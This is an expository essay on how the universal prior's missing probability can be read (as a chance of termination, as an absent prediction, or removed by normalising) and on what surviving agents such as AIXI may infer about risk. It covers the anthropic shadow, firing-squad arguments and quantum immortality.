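1. To approach the universal prior from below, a computer runs all programs in parallel. Whenever a program has printed $x$, the computer adds that program's weight to its total for $x$. The totals can rise but never fall.
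2. Suppose that no probability were missing. The probabilities of all strings of a given length would then add up to exactly 1. Once the computer's totals for these strings added up to 0.99, none of them could be more than 0.01 too low. By waiting longer it could reach any accuracy, so the prior would be computable.
3. But if the prior were computable, Putnam's argument would give a computable sequence in which every bit had a probability of 1/2 or less. The prior's probability for the first $t$ bits of this sequence would be at most $2^{-t}$, which falls towards zero.
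4. Some program prints this sequence, and the prior always gives the first $t$ bits at least that program's weight, which is above zero and never changes. This contradicts the third step, so some probability must be missing.

One can still define the prior left after removing every program with finite output, even if no algorithm can remove them. Leike and Hutter call this prior the *measure mixture* and show that for some universal machines it isn't *limit computable*, meaning that no procedure can produce estimates that converge to the right value. The universal prior's next-step probabilities are limit computable, although the procedure never indicates when its estimates are good enough.

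Oddly, the measure mixture can also make the agent ignore a program's clear prediction about the next bit because the program makes none about the bit after that. In the example, the mixture removes program C and, after rescaling, gives a probability of 2/3 to a 1. If B instead printed a single 0 and then stopped, the mixture would remove B as well, and the agent would become certain that the next bit was a 1.

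### Missing probability as a chance of termination

Under the interpretation that Martin and colleagues defend, the agent in the example has a 1/4 chance of dying before its next observation. They define death as the environment failing to produce another *percept*, which is an observation together with a reward. An agent such as AIXI chooses its actions by applying a rule to a history that ends with a percept. If no further percept comes, the agent can't apply the rule, so it never acts again.

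Martin and colleagues emphasise how general this definition is. Whatever chance of death an agent faces at each step, infinitely many semimeasures have exactly that much probability missing. For example, an engineer can use a semimeasure whose next-step probabilities add up to 0.99 to describe a machine with a 1% chance of breaking down each day. The chance that the machine makes at least a hundred daily observations is then $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. They also prove that a reward-maximising agent behaves as if death led to a permanent state with zero reward.

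For a single step, one can turn a semimeasure into an ordinary probability distribution by adding "no observation" as an extra outcome. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this the canonical completion. Wyeth and Hutter's *extension theorem* does the same for whole histories. It starts from any semimeasure with $\nu(\epsilon) = 1$ and proves that there is exactly one probability measure $P$, over finite and infinite histories together, for which

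$$\nu(x) = \sum_{y} P(xy) + P(x\mathcal{A}^{\infty})$$

The sum runs over all finite strings $y$, including the empty one. $P(xy)$ is the probability that the history is $xy$ and then ends, and $P(x\mathcal{A}^{\infty})$ is the probability that it begins with $x$ and never ends. So the probability that a history begins with $x$ includes both the histories that end and those that never do. The probability that it ends exactly at $x$ is $\nu(x)$ times the missing probability after $x$.

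In the example, $P$ gives 1/4 to the finite history 111, 1/2 to the endless string of 1s, and 1/4 to 111 followed by endless 0s. Wyeth and Hutter give another example, a semimeasure that assigns 1 to the empty string and $2^{-n-1}$ to every string of $n$ bits when $n$ is at least 1. Each nonempty string therefore gets half the probability a fair coin would give it. According to the theorem, this semimeasure describes a 1/2 chance that no bit ever arrives and a 1/2 chance of endless fair coin flips.

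The theorem shows that reading missing probability as a chance of termination is consistent with the rules of probability. It can't show that this reading is correct, because the equation for $P$ already assumes that histories can end.

### Missing probability as an absent prediction

Suppose instead that the agent is sure there will be a fourth bit, and that program C makes no prediction about it. Three quarters of the agent's weight then supports a definite prediction. The remaining quarter might go to 1, go to 0, or be split between them.

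Wyeth and Hutter propose representing this with a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that describes beliefs too incomplete for a single distribution to capture. In the example, the set contains every distribution that assigns a probability between 1/2 and 3/4 to 1 and the remaining probability to 0. In general, it contains every probability measure that assigns each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

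The extension theorem determines the probability $\nu$ gives to any event. An event gets the probability of all the endless histories in it, plus the probability of each finite history whose continuations all belong to the event. So "the next bit is 1" gets 1/2 and "the next bit is 0" gets 1/4, but "the next bit is 1 or 0" gets 1. The agent is certain that one of the two will come, even though their separate probabilities add up to only 3/4.

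The difference from termination becomes clearer if the fourth bit is a 1. If C's lack of output meant that observations would end, this bit would refute C. Only A would remain, and the agent would be certain that the fifth bit was also a 1. But if C made no prediction, the fourth bit can't refute it. One distribution in the credal set gives C's entire weight of 1/4 to the string 11110. Under that distribution, the fourth bit had a probability of 3/4 of being a 1 (1/2 from A and 1/4 from C), so the fifth has a probability of 2/3 of being a 1. An agent that updates every distribution in its set by Bayes' theorem ends up with a probability between 2/3 and 1 that the fifth bit is a 1.

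In the essay *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth argues that this is a natural way to understand the universal prior. In the mathematics of AIXI, some program computes what the agent sees, but the world need not be that program. So we needn't conclude that the world ends when the program's output does.

He adds that any real computer approximating the prior has a further gap, from programs that will print another bit but haven't done so yet. If program B took an hour to compute its 0, half of the total would be missing for that hour, yet nobody would call B's slowness a danger to the agent. A defender of termination can reply that this extra gap exists only in the approximation, but nobody looking at the two silent programs could tell which part of the gap came from a program that will never print another bit and which from one that is still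 computing.

An agent that represents its beliefs as a credal set still needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter explore a pessimistic rule, the Choquet integral, which in their setting values an action by the least favourable distribution in the set. Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for such pessimism.

### Normalisation

Solomonoff dealt with missing probability by dividing each next-step probability by their sum:

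$$\nu_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \frac{\nu(a \mid x)}{\sum_{b} \nu(b \mid x)}$$

In the example, this divides 1/2 and 1/4 by 3/4, which gives 2/3 and 1/3, so a 1 is still twice as likely as a 0. Wyeth describes this as "donating" the missing probability to the programs that do make a prediction.

People who accept the termination reading can use these numbers too. If there is a 1/2 chance of a 1, a 1/4 chance of a 0 and a 1/4 chance of no next bit, then 2/3 is the probability that the next bit is a 1 *given that there is a next bit*. They disagree only with someone who treats 2/3 as the whole forecast.

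| How the agent treats the missing 1/4 | Next bit is 1 | Next bit is 0 | No further observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a chance of termination | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| As an absent prediction | Between 1/2 and 3/4 | Between 1/4 and 1/2 | 0 |
| By normalising | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

Lattimore and colleagues consider Solomonoff's rule the most attractive way to normalise, but acknowledge that there are others. They write that most researchers have kept the unnormalised prior because it is technically more convenient. For prediction the convenience is small, since the next-step probabilities are only limit computable with or without normalisation.

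Wyeth suggests it might be more natural to normalise each hypothesis separately before averaging. This makes a difference when a hypothesis is missing only part of its probability. Suppose a program D, also with weight 1/4, replaces program C. D prints a 0 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stops. The total for a 1 is still 1/2, the total for a 0 rises to 3/8, and 1/8 is missing. Solomonoff's rule gives a 1 a probability of 4/7, or about 0.57. If the agent normalises D before averaging, D predicts a 0 with certainty, and the probability of a 1 is 1/2.

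Wyeth also suggests assuming that the missing probability always goes where it would increase the forecaster's loss most. If she measures her loss in bits, then in the original example with program C she should give a 1 a probability of 1/2. Her expected loss is then exactly one bit under every distribution in the credal set, whereas with a forecast of 2/3 it could be almost 1.09 bits. So even someone who is sure that another bit is coming can assign the missing probability in several ways, and it's hard to say that any of them is the right one.

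### Does the universal prior's missing probability track danger?

Wyeth and Hutter write that they know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death. In his essay, Wyeth gives two reasons to think it doesn't.

His first point is that the universal prior has a lot of missing probability after histories with short descriptions, whether or not anything dangerous happens there. A program that stops has to specify where it stops. Suppose it takes 8 bits to specify "after $2^{20}$ observations" and 20 bits to specify an unremarkable number of about the same size. A program that stops at $2^{20}$ then has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ times the weight of an otherwise identical program that stops at the other number. An agent that treated missing probability as danger would see more danger at its 1,048,577th observation than at the ones just before and after it. Wyeth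 grants that the moment of an agent's destruction may also have a short description, since it happens only once, but so do many other moments.

Lattimore and colleagues prove that the effect can be extreme. For any number $n$, they construct a history by running all programs in parallel and tracking the total weight found so far for each of the two possible next bits. As soon as one total exceeds $2^{-n}$, they add the *other* bit to the history and repeat. Each step rules out programs with more than $2^{-n}$ of the total weight, so the history must eventually stop growing. When it does, neither continuation has a weight above $2^{-n}$.

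The history has a much larger weight, because a short program containing only the recipe and the number $n$ can print it. For $n = 100$, writing down the number takes about 13 bits, so the history has a weight of about $2^{-13}$, ignoring a constant factor for the recipe. Its two continuations have a combined weight of at most $2^{-99}$. The probability that another bit comes is therefore around $2^{-86}$, again ignoring the constant. Almost all the remaining probability comes from programs that stop printing, such as the one that follows the recipe and then goes on searching for ever, even though nothing in the construction involves anything being destroyed.

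The other reason is that an agent can expect to be destroyed without expecting its observations to end. AIXI is outside the environment it models, and it has no special hypothesis about the machine it runs on. If it predicts that a rock will crush its camera, it might expect a blank picture from then on and no further effect from its actions. Wyeth compares this to how he pictures the time after his own death, either as blackness or as events he can watch but not influence. He expects his consciousness to end when he dies, but he doubts that AIXI would be wrong to predict blank input.

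The three programs can illustrate this too. Suppose the agent is a robot whose camera sends a 1 when it is light and a 0 when it is dark. In program B, a rock crushes the robot after the third observation, and the signal is 0 from then on. In program C, the robot is unharmed, but a bug makes the program loop forever. The robot's chance of destruction is then B's 1/4, and the missing 1/4 is unrelated to its destruction.

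Because shorter programs get more weight, cases like B will probably outweigh hypotheses in which the robot's destruction ends its observations. A program that simulates a robot and copies out the signal at the end of a wire can keep copying after the rock has fallen. To stop, it needs an extra instruction specifying which events count as the end. If that instruction takes 10 bits, the program that continues with blank input has 1,024 times the weight of the one that stops. The robot can't correct these odds by observation, because the two programs' predictions differ only after its destruction, when it can't check them.

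These are good objections to treating the universal prior's missing probability as an estimate of danger. They are much weaker against the engineer's semimeasure for a machine that breaks down on 1% of days, because she included the missing probability to represent the chance of a breakdown. The generality that Martin and colleagues emphasise is useful to her, since she can represent any pattern of risk this way. But it doesn't follow that the missing probability in a mixture of programs nobody chose matches the actual risks.

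It also matters whether one takes a program as a literal description of the environment. If the environment really is program C, no fourth observation will come, whatever the reason for C's silence. This supports the termination reading, but saying that observations will end is a weaker claim than saying that the agent is in danger. According to Wyeth and Hutter, the mainstream view goes further and equates the end of a history with the agent's death. But Wyeth notes that most theorems assume the true environment never ends and allow for endings only in the agent's beliefs. *On the Computability of AIXI* uses "the environment ended" as an informal expression that its proofs don't depend on, and it explicitly stays out of the philosophical debate about whether to expect such endings.

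### Predicting part of an unpredictable sequence

How the agent treats missing probability often makes little difference in the long run. If its observations come from a computable probability measure, the universal prior's predictions converge to the true probabilities. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the missing probability shrinks to zero. Lattimore and colleagues found that this can fail when only part of the sequence follows a computable rule.

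In some sequences, every second bit copies the bit before it, as in 00 11 11 00 11. The bits in odd positions can be anything, and an opponent might even choose them to cause trouble, but a child would soon learn to predict the copies. The same problem arises in classification, where a learner sees an image of a letter, names the letter, and then sees the next image. A simple rule may connect images to letters even if no computable rule determines which image comes next. Whether the universal prior can learn such rules was an open question for six years.

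They proved that the normalised prior can. Their result covers every computable rule that uses the history to either predict the next bit or make no prediction. If such a rule makes infinitely many predictions and all of them are right, the normalised probability of the bits it predicts converges to 1.

The proof concerns programs that print the history so far and then break the rule. One can use the rule to detect the first break, and so convert each of these programs into one that prints the string up to that point and halts. Among all programs whose output begins with the history, those that print exactly the history and halt have a share of the total weight that tends to zero as the history grows along any infinite sequence. The wrong bit's share of the prediction therefore tends to zero too.

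The unnormalised prior can fail at the same task. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues join histories like the one they constructed for $n = 100$, choosing each so that the missing probability repeatedly gets close to 1. They then write every bit twice. Just before the second copy of a bit, the missing probability still exceeds some fixed level infinitely often, so the probability of the correct copy doesn't converge to 1 as the agent sees more copies.

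The unnormalised prior still comes to favour the correct copy over the wrong one by any factor you like, because normalisation doesn't change the ratio between the two bits. For example, it might give 0.3 to the correct bit and 0.0003 to the wrong one, with nearly 0.7 assigned to neither. Normalising raises the 0.3 to 0.999. Anyone who had to bet on one of the two bits would choose the same one with either prior. Lattimore and colleagues note that the unnormalised probability of the correct copy never falls below a certain positive constant.

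Wyeth sees the result as support for treating missing probability as unallocated, and writes that he has never heard another sensible high-level explanation for the result. It does count against reserving probability for an end when one knows that no end is coming. But every sequence in these theorems is infinite, so a predictor that allows for termination is bound to lose something by doing so.

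The same bias affects any score that counts only the bits that arrive. In the example with programs A, B and C, a 1 adds one bit to the unnormalised forecaster's loss and about 0.58 to the normalised forecaster's. A 0 adds 2 bits and about 1.58. Normalising lowers the loss by about 0.42 bits whichever arrives, and if nothing arrives, the agent adds nothing to its score. The forecast that allowed for termination could therefore never score better on the agent's own record, even if it were exactly right. An engineer who ran a thousand such machines and saw 250 of them go silent after the third bit would have a record of 250 outcomes to which the normalised forecast gave a probability of zero.

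## What an agent may infer from having survived

No agent's record can include its own termination. Suppose a machine has made one observation a day for 10,000 days. Its record would show that it survived every day whether it was sturdy or just flimsy and lucky. Can the machine infer anything from that record about its chance of breaking down tomorrow?

An agent that updates by Bayes' theorem will conclude that it is fairly safe, and grow more confident the longer it lasts. Martin and colleagues proved that as long as AIXI survives, its estimate of its own chance of dying tends to zero, even if the true chance doesn't. They treat missing probability as a chance of termination. That is doubtful for the universal prior as a whole, but the reasoning applies to any agent that gives some weight to hypotheses about its own risk.

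### A risky environment and its safe twin

An environment is *risky* if it has missing probability after some history, and *safe* otherwise. Normalising a risky environment produces a safe one that predicts the same observations in the same proportions but never ends.

For example, suppose at each step a risky environment sends a robot a 1 with probability 0.6, sends it a 0 with probability 0.3, and destroys it with probability 0.1. The safe twin sends a 1 with probability 2/3 and a 0 with probability 1/3. Either bit is 0.9 times as likely in the risky environment as in the safe twin, so each step the robot survives multiplies the ratio of the risky environment's weight to the safe twin's by 0.9.

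In general, let $R_0$ be the ratio at the start, $R_t$ the ratio after $t$ survived steps, and $L_k$ the risky environment's missing probability at step $k$ of the agent's history. Then

$$R_t = R_0 \prod_{k=1}^{t} (1 - L_k)$$

No factor in the product exceeds 1, so the ratio can never rise while the agent survives, and it falls at every step where the agent survives a real risk (Martin and colleagues, Theorem 10). Only the agent's termination could raise the ratio, but the agent cannot update after that.

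If the robot considers only these two environments and starts with equal weights, its beliefs change as follows:

| Steps survived | Belief in the risky environment | Estimated chance of termination at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% |

If the robot is in fact in the risky environment, its true chance of termination is 10% in every row.

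Giving the risky environment a head start only delays this. Suppose its program is five bits shorter than the twin's, so it starts out 32 times as likely. It is still ahead after 32 steps, by about 1.1 to 1, but not after 33. Each further bit would extend its lead by six or seven steps. If the risk were 0.1% per step, the same five bits would keep it ahead for about 3,500 steps.

The theorem concerns only the ratio between the agent's beliefs in the twins. Belief in the risky environment can still rise for a while if the observations rule out other hypotheses, but belief in its safe twin then rises by at least as large a factor.

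### The limit, and what it assumes

By Theorem 9, if the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated chance of termination tends to zero with probability 1, whatever actions it takes.

Theorem 11 reaches the same conclusion for an environment that is computable and risky. The proof goes roughly like this:

1. If a computer can calculate the risky environment's probabilities, it can also rescale them. The safe twin is therefore computable too, and the universal prior gives it some weight.
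2. When observations come from the safe twin, the universal prior's forecasts converge to the twin's. The expected total of the squared gaps between the two forecasts, over all time, is at most $\ln 2$ times the length in bits of the twin's shortest program. For a 100-bit program the total is about 69, so on average the gap can reach 0.1 at no more than about 6,900 steps.
3. The real observations come from the risky environment. But that environment never gives a history a higher probability than its twin does, so the expected total can't be any larger.
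4. A finite total means that the gaps shrink to zero. Since the twin has no missing probability, AIXI's own missing probability shrinks to zero as well.

All three theorems assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Theorem 10 also requires the safe twin to be among them, but it doesn't require a particular prior. Theorem 11 depends on the universal prior, and Martin and colleagues note that it doesn't hold for every Bayesian mixture.

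The conclusion of Theorem 11 holds "with probability 1", but in an environment with a 10% risk at every step, the chance of surviving forever is zero, so a statement about the limit describes histories that almost never occur. The second step of the proof keeps the theorem from being nearly empty in this case, because it also covers the typical histories of the safe twin, and an agent that happened to keep surviving would have such a history. The robot in the table is already badly wrong after 20 steps, so its error doesn't depend on the limit.

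An agent that knew the true environment would keep allowing for a 10% risk. So the more danger AIXI survives, the more its behaviour can differ from that agent's.

### The agent that never jumps

AIXI's confidence extends only to the path it takes. Martin and colleagues describe an environment with two actions. One is always safe and always leads to the same observation. The other is jumping off a cliff, which is certain to end the agent's observations. AIXI never jumps, because the reward after death is effectively zero and it can get more by staying where it is.

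The environment has no missing probability along the path the agent actually follows. Each step therefore leaves the agent's odds between the risky environment and a safe alternative unchanged, so it can go on for a million steps without becoming any less convinced that jumping would kill it. It learns that it will survive if it acts as it has been acting, which is weaker than learning that nothing can kill it.

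An agent that walks along a narrow ledge every day, with a 10% chance of falling each time, will be almost sure that the ledge is harmless if it survives for a few months. Agents lose their fear of a danger by taking the risk and surviving, but not by avoiding it.

Suppose the ledge-walker also knows about the cliff. Its survival so far equally supports the hypothesis that only the ledge is harmless and the hypothesis that nothing can kill it. Its experience will favor neither until it jumps, so which one it finds more probable depends only on their prior weights. If "nothing can kill it" has the shorter program, and therefore more prior weight, walking the ledge could eventually persuade the agent that jumping is safe.

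### Could the survivor have observed anything else?

Martin and colleagues call AIXI's situation an *observation selection effect*, because AIXI experiences only the histories in which it stays alive. Bostrom (2013), in *Observation selection theory and cosmological fine–tuning*, explains that such effects arise when our instruments sample only part of what we want to know about, or sample it unevenly. His example is a very large poll by the magazine *Literary Digest* before the American presidential election of 1936. It predicted an easy win for Alf Landon, but Franklin D. Roosevelt won in a landslide. An agent such as AIXI may be misled if it takes its survival at face value, as anyone who trusted the poll was.

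The case for updating is that the robot was certain to survive ten steps if its environment was safe and had a 35% chance if it was risky. Its survival therefore favours the safe environment by almost three to one.

The argument against treating survival as evidence is that the robot can observe something after ten steps only if it has survived, whichever environment it is in. Given that it is observing something, survival then has a probability of 1 under both hypotheses and can't favour either.

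A story by the philosopher John Leslie makes the second argument look very odd. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty expert marksmen. They all fire, and he survives. Most people think he should suspect that they meant to miss, rather than decide that there is nothing to explain because he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him. If each marksman has a 10% chance of missing by accident, the chance that all fifty do so is $10^{-50}$. Even if he had thought the odds of a plot to spare him were only one in a million, a plot is now far more likely than fifty accidents.

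This matters to philosophers mainly because of *fine-tuning*, the claim that life could exist only if certain physical constants fell within a narrow range. Some see this as evidence that someone designed the universe. Elliott Sober objected that nobody could have observed constants that rule out observers. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that this objection would also rule out obviously correct inferences in everyday cases such as the firing squad. He thinks the trouble comes from confusion about which information to treat as background when judging how likely the evidence was.

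That seems to be the right diagnosis for the prisoner. If he treats "I am alive after the shots" as background, it is certain under every hypothesis. But he had beliefs about the squad before anyone fired, and they didn't include his survival. AIXI is in the same position because it has its prior weights before it faces any risk. Fine-tuning is a harder case because nobody had beliefs before the universe could support life.

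A LessWrong post, *Leslie's firing squad can't save the fine-tuning argument*, defends the reply that Leslie attacked, but does so from a first-person perspective and rejects the idea of observation selection effects altogether. A commenter on the post makes a point more useful here, that the marksmen might have been bad shots or God might have deflected the bullets. Survival supports every hypothesis that made it likely, so the prisoner has to rely on prior probabilities to choose between them.

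### The anthropic shadow

Most people who estimate natural risks resemble someone born long after the shooting more than they resemble the prisoner. They rely on a geological record of asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions that began before anyone was making forecasts. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that such records make us underestimate the risk of the most destructive events, because a catastrophe that wiped out all observers can't appear in any observer's past. They call this gap in the record the *anthropic shadow*.

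In their simplest model, a supervolcanic eruption happens in some period with probability $P = 0.5$, and humans survive it with probability $Q = 0.1$. Given that humans exist now, the probability that the eruption happened is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ} = \frac{0.05}{0.55} = \frac{1}{11}$$

The original probability of 1/2 is 5.5 times as large, and they conclude that the true probability is 5.5 times our estimate from the record. This factor grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero, so they write that we should have no confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly destroy humanity.

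Ćirković and colleagues applied this to an argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees. Cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon for about 4.5 billion years with far more energy than any particle collider can produce. Hut and Rees thought the survival of both showed that colliders were safe. Ćirković and colleagues argued that the Earth's survival should not reassure us, because we would not be here to know if a collision had destroyed it.

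Evidence from elsewhere can avoid the bias that comes from having survived. For example, astronomers can estimate the risk of a collision with a passing star by studying the Sun's neighbourhood. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for a limit on the rate of cosmic catastrophes that didn't depend on our own survival.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, tobycrisford asked in 2019 what the reasoning behind the effect was, and in 2022 published *Against Anthropic Shadow* (both are listed on the forum's *Anthropic shadow* page). The most thorough criticism is Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas imagines Jack, a member of the $n$th generation of people on Earth. Before each generation, a supervolcano may erupt, with unknown probability, and each eruption has a known chance of killing everyone. Jack counts the eruptions in the record,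 none of which killed everyone. Thomas argues that if the record is long enough, Jack should become confident that the true rate is close to the observed one, just as if he were counting heads in a series of coin flips.

To see what happens to the factor of 5.5, suppose Jack's record covers 11 periods and contains one eruption, and that people survive each eruption with probability 0.1. He wants to compare an eruption rate of 1/2 per period with a rate of 1/11.

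| | If the rate is 1/2 | If the rate is 1/11 | Which rate it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people survive all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given that they survive | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row shows the anthropic shadow. If the rate is 1/2, we should expect one eruption in 11 periods among worlds with survivors, because worlds with more eruptions seldom have survivors. But worlds with such a high rate rarely have any survivors, so having survived is itself evidence against that rate, and this evidence is much stronger. Thomas thinks that Ćirković and colleagues neglected it.

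Together, the two effects give exactly the odds for an ordinary coin that has landed heads once in 11 flips. This is because once Jack knows that there was one eruption, the chance that people survived it is 0.1 whatever the rate is, so survival gives him no further evidence about the rate. Thomas compares this to a man who flips a coin while his dog sometimes barks at heads. Someone who has already counted the heads can ignore the dog's silence.

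Ćirković and colleagues could have found this in their own paper. When they extend their model to a series of possible disasters, they give every rate $\alpha$ and every lethality $\beta$ the same prior probability. After $k$ disasters in $N$ periods and no extinction, they find that the probability of each pair is proportional to

$$\alpha^k (1-\alpha)^{N-k} (1-\beta)^k$$

The part that contains $\alpha$ is the same as for a coin and is highest at $\alpha = k/N$, the observed frequency. Survival affects only the part about how deadly the disasters are.

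### Why the shadow seems real

Thomas describes a woman fishing with a net that has six-inch holes. She catches only big fish, but this is little evidence about whether there are small ones, since she couldn't have caught any. Jack's position looks just like hers. But if someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes would be evidence that there were no small fish. She still couldn't have caught any, so knowing what she could have caught isn't enough to determine whether she has evidence about small fish.

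He makes a similar point about a researcher who finds ten people aged 100 on a Mediterranean diet and notes that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet if the researcher went looking for centenarians, but it would be good evidence if he had chosen the ten at random in their youth and they had all reached 100. AIXI resembles the second study, because it follows a life of unknown length from the beginning.

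Jack's case is less clear, since he wouldn't have existed if an earlier eruption had killed everyone. Thomas therefore adds Jill, who studies the Earth's record from the safety of Mars. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so even Ćirković and colleagues should let her treat the survival of people on Earth as evidence. Once Jack and Jill have told each other everything they know, the only difference left is that he knows "I am Jack" and she knows "I am Jill", and it's hard to see how that could bear on the rate of eruptions.

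The same reasoning raises Tegmark and Bostrom's estimate of the typical time between cosmic catastrophes. They took the existence of observers as given, used only the Earth's rather late formation as evidence, and concluded with 95% confidence that this time is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas also counts the fact that no catastrophe has happened here since the Big Bang, which raises the minimum to 4.5 billion years.

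Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed assumption about people who don't know who they are. Suppose someone doesn't know whether the world contains 10 people or 100. Learning which person he is then favours the smaller world by ten to one, because he was more likely to be that person there. An eruption that ends humanity reduces the number of people who ever live, so learning who one is could make eruptions seem more likely than their known chance. Thomas thinks people in ordinary situations should follow the known chance and not worry about what they would have believed if they hadn't known who they were.

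Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to handle this ignorance directly. They multiply the probability that a person with all of one's memories would exist by the probability of being that person out of some larger group, called the *reference class*. Their method treats one's existence as evidence, because one might not have existed.

We can apply the method to 1,000 robots that start out in the same environment. After ten steps, all 1,000 are still running if the environment is safe, but only about 349 if it is risky. The more robots survive, the more likely it is that one of them has the same memories as the robot asking the question. If the reference class contains every robot that started, we compare 1,000/1,000 with 349/1,000, which is the same ratio that AIXI would use. Survival is no evidence of safety if the class contains only the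 survivors, because we then compare 1,000/1,000 with 349/349.

Someone who insists that the robot could only have observed its own survival has in effect left the destroyed robots out of the reference class. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of class doesn't affect any substantive conclusion as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class without the destroyed robots seems too small for a question about how many robots get destroyed.

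### One survivor and all the survivors

Survivors that update correctly are well calibrated as a group, although it may seem worrying that those in dangerous places become so confident. Suppose an engineer puts 1,000 robots in safe environments and 1,000 in environments with a 10% risk of destruction per step, without telling any robot which kind it is in. After 20 steps, all 1,000 robots in the safe environments are still running, along with about 122 of the others. Each of these 1,122 survivors assigns a probability of 11% to being in a risky environment, and 11% of them are in one. Each expects a 1.1% chance of destruction at the next step, and about 12 of them, or 1.1%, will be destroyed.

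But all 12 come from the risky environments, where the true rate is still 10%. The 122 robots there all underestimate their danger by a factor of nine, for the same reason. If the engineer had put every robot in a risky environment, every survivor would be wrong despite updating correctly, because their equal prior weights would be a poor match for what the engineer did.

The engineer can see the robots that have gone silent, so she would soon find out the true rate. Watching the others helps a surviving robot reject the theory that the environment is safe for everyone. It doesn't help the robot reject the safe twin, the theory that the danger is real but this one robot is exempt, because the twin predicts everything that a survivor would see in the risky environment, including the destruction of all the other robots.

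No observation a survivor makes can count against this theory, so the agent must give it a low prior weight to stay sensible. For a person, that weight could be very low without being zero. Suppose it takes 20 more bits to state that a certain woman can't die than to state that she is like everyone else. The odds against her being exempt from death are then about a million to one. If one person in a hundred of her generation lives to 100, reaching that age only shortens the odds to about 10,000 to one. If people her age then have a one in three chance of dying each year, she would have to live to 123 before she should think she is probably exempt.

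## When only some successors go on observing

If the many-worlds interpretation is right, that woman will live to 123 in some branches even if she is as mortal as everyone else. Quantum physics gives people a tiny chance of surviving almost anything, and under this interpretation anything that can happen does happen in some branch. A few people have concluded from this that everyone should expect to live for ever.

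They usually start from an imaginary device that tosses a quantum coin, for example by measuring a particle that is equally likely to be found spin up or spin down. On heads the device does nothing, and on tails it instantly kills the player. Under the many-worlds interpretation both outcomes occur, each in its own branch. The *Born rule*, which physicists use to predict how often each outcome comes up, gives each branch half of the *branch weight*. After ten rounds the player is alive only in a branch of weight 1/1024. Should she have expected to survive with probability 1 or 1/1024?

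According to *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009), Hugh Everett, who devised the many-worlds interpretation, privately believed that it made him immortal, possibly as early as 1957. The physicist Max Tegmark made the *quantum suicide* thought experiment famous in the late 1990s. People call its extension to every cause of death *quantum immortality*.

In *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality*, O'Brien (2025) divides supporters of the many-worlds interpretation into two camps. Immortalists, such as Tegmark, think the player should be certain that she will find herself alive. Mortalists, including the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosophers David Papineau and David Wallace, think she should expect what she would expect in a single world governed by chance.

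### The argument for expecting to survive

The immortalist argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Every outcome occurs, so there is sure to be a branch in which the player survives all ten rounds.
2. Nobody experiences the branches in which she has no successor.
3. Her expectations about what she will find should range only over experiences.
4. She should therefore be certain that she will find herself alive.

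The philosopher David Lewis defended this reasoning in *How Many Lives Has Schrödinger's Cat?*, a lecture published in 2004. *Expecting Immortality* (2007) quotes his remark that nobody should expect the experience of being dead, "because there is no such experience". The University of Manchester's *David Lewis and Science Fiction* traces this view to about 1960, when he read a story about a company that claimed to transmit travellers but copied them and killed the originals. Lewis thought this wasn't very nefarious as long as the killing was painless, and he wrote in a 2001 letter that "One surviving branch is good enough".

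### Does every outcome occur?

The first premise holds only if the many-worlds interpretation is true. Someone who gives that interpretation a 50% chance, and accepts the rest of the argument, should give herself only a 50.05% chance of surviving ten rounds.

The many-worlds interpretation is also still in dispute. In *Against Many Worlds*, Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue that no many-worlds account of the Born rule can succeed. Mortalists who believe in many worlds need an answer to this as much as immortalists do, because the mortalists' figure of 1/1024 comes from the Born rule.

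Even under many worlds, some possible outcomes may never occur. *Is quantum immortality a real thing* (2025) reports Wallace's point that leftover interference from likelier outcomes should swamp branches of extremely low weight, so that those branches never exist. A weight of 1/1024 is far too large for this to matter, but it might matter for branches in which someone survives for a million years.

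The argument may not need quantum physics. Turchin points out in *Forever and Again* that a large enough universe would contain many copies of each person, including some who survive what kills the others. He calls the general idea *multiverse immortality*. The idea also requires a theory of personal identity on which a surviving copy counts as you.

### Does nobody experience the other branches?

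Tegmark thinks the argument works only if the player dies before she can notice that she is doomed, because people often experience dying even though they don't experience being dead. He doesn't believe in quantum immortality, because he expects his awareness to fade gradually in old age.

Mallah imagines that the device wounds the unlucky player, who then takes several minutes to die. Playing would be a bad idea, because after the toss there would be one healthy player and one dying one. The healthy player gains nothing when the other dies, and her physical state is the same as if the other had died at once. Mallah therefore concludes that a quicker death doesn't make the game safer.

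Even a painless delay causes trouble. Suppose the device waits a minute after each toss before it kills anyone, and the player keeps her eyes shut. During that minute, she should apparently give a probability of 1/2 to being in the heads branch and 1/2 to being in the tails branch. If she was certain before the toss that she would survive, her confidence has dropped to 1/2 although she has learned nothing surprising. If she gave herself a 1/2 chance from the start, then adding one uneventful minute has lowered the probability she gives to surviving from 1 to 1/2.

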